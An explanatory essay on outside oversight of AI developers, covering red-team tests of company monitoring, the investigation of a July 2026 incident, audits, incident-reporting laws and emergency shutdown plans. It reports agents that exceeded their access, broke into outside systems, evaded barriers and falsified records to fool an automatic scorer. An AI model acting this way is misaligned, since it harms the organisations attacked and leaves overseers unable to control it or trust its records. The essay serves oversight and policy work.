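Some outsiders have tested a company's safeguards by attacking them directly. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, the AI evaluation group, finished three weeks of trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In October one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests revealed new vulnerabilities.

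This is much better evidence than a policy, but finding flaws does not show that monitoring is bad, because a skilled attacker with three weeks will usually find some. Repeating the test after the company has made repairs, with a new team and the same amount of time, would be more informative.

METR also assesses whole companies. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that repeating such assessments periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it is released.

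The July accident supports this view. On 26 June, the day METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the company's package service. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release evaluation would not have examined it.

### What investigators could see in July

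The terms of access can affect what outside investigators find, as they did after the July accident. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the three researchers saw came from 7 July or later. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so they were not asked to judge the decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, when staff had their best chance to prevent the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes clear that the public depends on OpenAI's account of events before and after the attack. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

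OpenAI originally planned for two days on site but invited the researchers back twice. Each visit gave them more data and changed what they could conclude:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, then about 280 | nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | how agents reasoned and what they discussed, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
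| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | the course of the agents' joint projects, and that some agents had falsified records |

OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, this check suggested they had transcripts for only a minority of the activity, and a larger check by OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public might never have learned about the falsified records.

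The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out restart experiments like those that changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. A developer could contain a model and still allow such experiments by keeping a sealed copy that investigators can run on an isolated machine.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Sol had also produced about 5% of the agents' activity in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called this method "laughably unacceptable" if the models really are scheming. Wijk and colleagues had already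 explained in the report that the work would have been impossible in the time without AI. They could have reduced the risk of being misled by checking a sample with an unrelated open model on OpenAI's own machines, much as Hugging Face did in its investigation.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. A more worrying influence is that they need companies to keep inviting them. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

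OpenAI could also remove any unpublished information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and cut some details of how it had trained the main model. The researchers say the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Every such report should include a statement like this, because readers have no other way to judge what is missing.

### Root-cause investigations

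On 28 July, a day before agreeing to these terms, METR published a more ambitious proposal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents defy their users or developers, and wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. Under the proposal, investigators would determine what the agents did, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

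The July investigation met only part of this standard:

| What METR proposes | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | a bit over 90% of the message board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | outside the agreement |
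| Judge the planned repairs | outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | six days on site |

For the deepest investigations, METR suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could identify a cause that investigators couldn't find in transcripts, but repeating the training of a leading model is very expensive. Investigators would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training.

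*If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why investigators should look for other causes before blaming the model's aims. A harmful action may have an innocent explanation, such as a misunderstanding, and researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found explanations of this kind. Anthropic made the opposite mistake when it first attributed its own incidents to operational failures. Either mistake can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

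No company could fully investigate every incident. METR's May report alone documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators should pick some near misses as well as cases that caused harm.

### Regular audits

Unlike an investigation, an audit can look for weaknesses before something goes wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make decisions. They would review it again after a major release or a serious incident, because their earlier conclusions may no longer hold.

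The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

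Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, to keep them independent. They also suggest a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but the proposed safeguards would constrain those organisations too.

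Aviation has gone further than voluntary audits. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aircraft accidents and can demand evidence by subpoena. It does not decide who is liable, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in claims for damages. An investigator with similar powers over AI companies would not depend on their permission for future access.

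The comparison with aviation has limits. Crash investigators can compare an aircraft with an approved design and inspect others of the same type, but AI developers have few settled standards and may have replaced a model before an investigation ends. Outside oversight sometimes fails in aviation too, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. AI auditors could also come to depend on developers, because developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

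### Reporting duties in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires this of developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties for these developers since August 2026.

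| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; a catastrophe; some deception of the developer by a model | death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline after discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
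| Who is told | the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Models used only internally | covered | mostly not covered while the model is used only for research or development |

California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or actions of a model. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents. The Future of Life Institute points to an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits.

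It is unclear whether the July accident was reportable under either law. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so in California only the clause on deception could apply. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. In Europe, the main model was probably exempt as a research prototype, but the law might have covered Sol's small share of the attack if Sol was already on the European market.

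Faster reporting in July would have changed little, because OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it found the stolen credentials. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 12 July, a day after Hugging Face's secrets leaked. Europe's five-day deadline would have been 2 July, leaving nine days to act before the leak. Even then, someone at the agency would have had to recognize why agents exchanging messages mattered, which OpenAI's own on-call staff had not done.

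The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when a developer discovers it, so a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Requiring developers by law to search their logs regularly would address this problem better than shortening the deadline.

Neither law requires a developer whose agents have broken into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation, though other laws on data breaches may. The organisation needs to know most urgently, because it can replace stolen passwords and fix the flaw. A report to an office in California would not have helped the Australian agency unless someone passed it on.

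### Emergency shutdowns

Governments also need a plan for incidents that the developer cannot stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes one for cases where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. A response plan is no use if regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to make that outcome less likely in advance. For example, they could make sure that people can physically shut down power supplies.

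The plan treats accidents and deliberate resistance differently. In an accident, agents might compete for computing power faster than people can follow. The harm should stop once the agents are disconnected from each other, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A system that deliberately resists control will adapt, so officials should prepare increasingly drastic steps, such as isolating some machines, then cutting off networks, and finally shutting off the power supply.

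OpenAI's agents don't fit neatly in either category. They began to cooperate without anyone planning it, as in an accident, but they also looked for ways around the barriers. Officials in a similar emergency may have to act before they know which category it belongs to. A circuit breaker is a reasonable first step because it is easy to reverse.

After containing the system, responders must remove the threat before they restore anything, or they will recreate the conditions that caused the emergency. OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July.

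Shutting systems down can also do serious harm. Gruetzemacher warns that a power cut could stop life-support equipment, and that losing digital infrastructure could disrupt supply chains. Suppose disconnecting a data centre costs its customers $50 million, while a real runaway system would cause $2 billion of damage if it stayed connected. If disconnecting prevents all that damage, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 2.5% (50/2,000). If the customers have good backups and lose only $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

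Preparing for shutdowns makes it easier to order one early, while the evidence is still uncertain. Gruetzemacher prioritizes food supplies, medicines and backup power, which would also help in other disasters.

The plan does not cover how to detect and verify an emergency, two of OpenAI's main problems in July. Gruetzemacher also says that governments can introduce circuit breakers with relatively little political difficulty. This is plausible for an automatic switch in a data centre, but much less so for dividing up a national network, which the plan includes for more severe accidents.

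### Secrecy and candour

Publishing every incident report in full would be a mistake, because a report may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet repaired or explain how an agent got past a monitor. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymous summaries instead. This protects secrets, but customers will not be able to tell which developer had the accidents. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or an edited version, and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators.

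Staggering disclosure can also resolve much of the conflict. A developer could warn the affected organisation at once and the government within days, then publish an account after the repairs. The public account should still include the developer's name, the harm and when staff first noticed a problem. These facts rarely help an attacker, and outsiders can use them to judge how quickly the developer responded.

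Candour is hard to protect because a company that expects a lawsuit may write less down or search its logs less thoroughly. Punishing a company for every accident it reports would make this worse. A better rule would follow the principle of no-blame reporting and reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding an accident or failing to look for one.

Sharing secrets with investigators also gives attackers more places to steal them from. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk is lower when investigators work on the developer's premises, as the July investigators did, but the developer then has more control over what they see.
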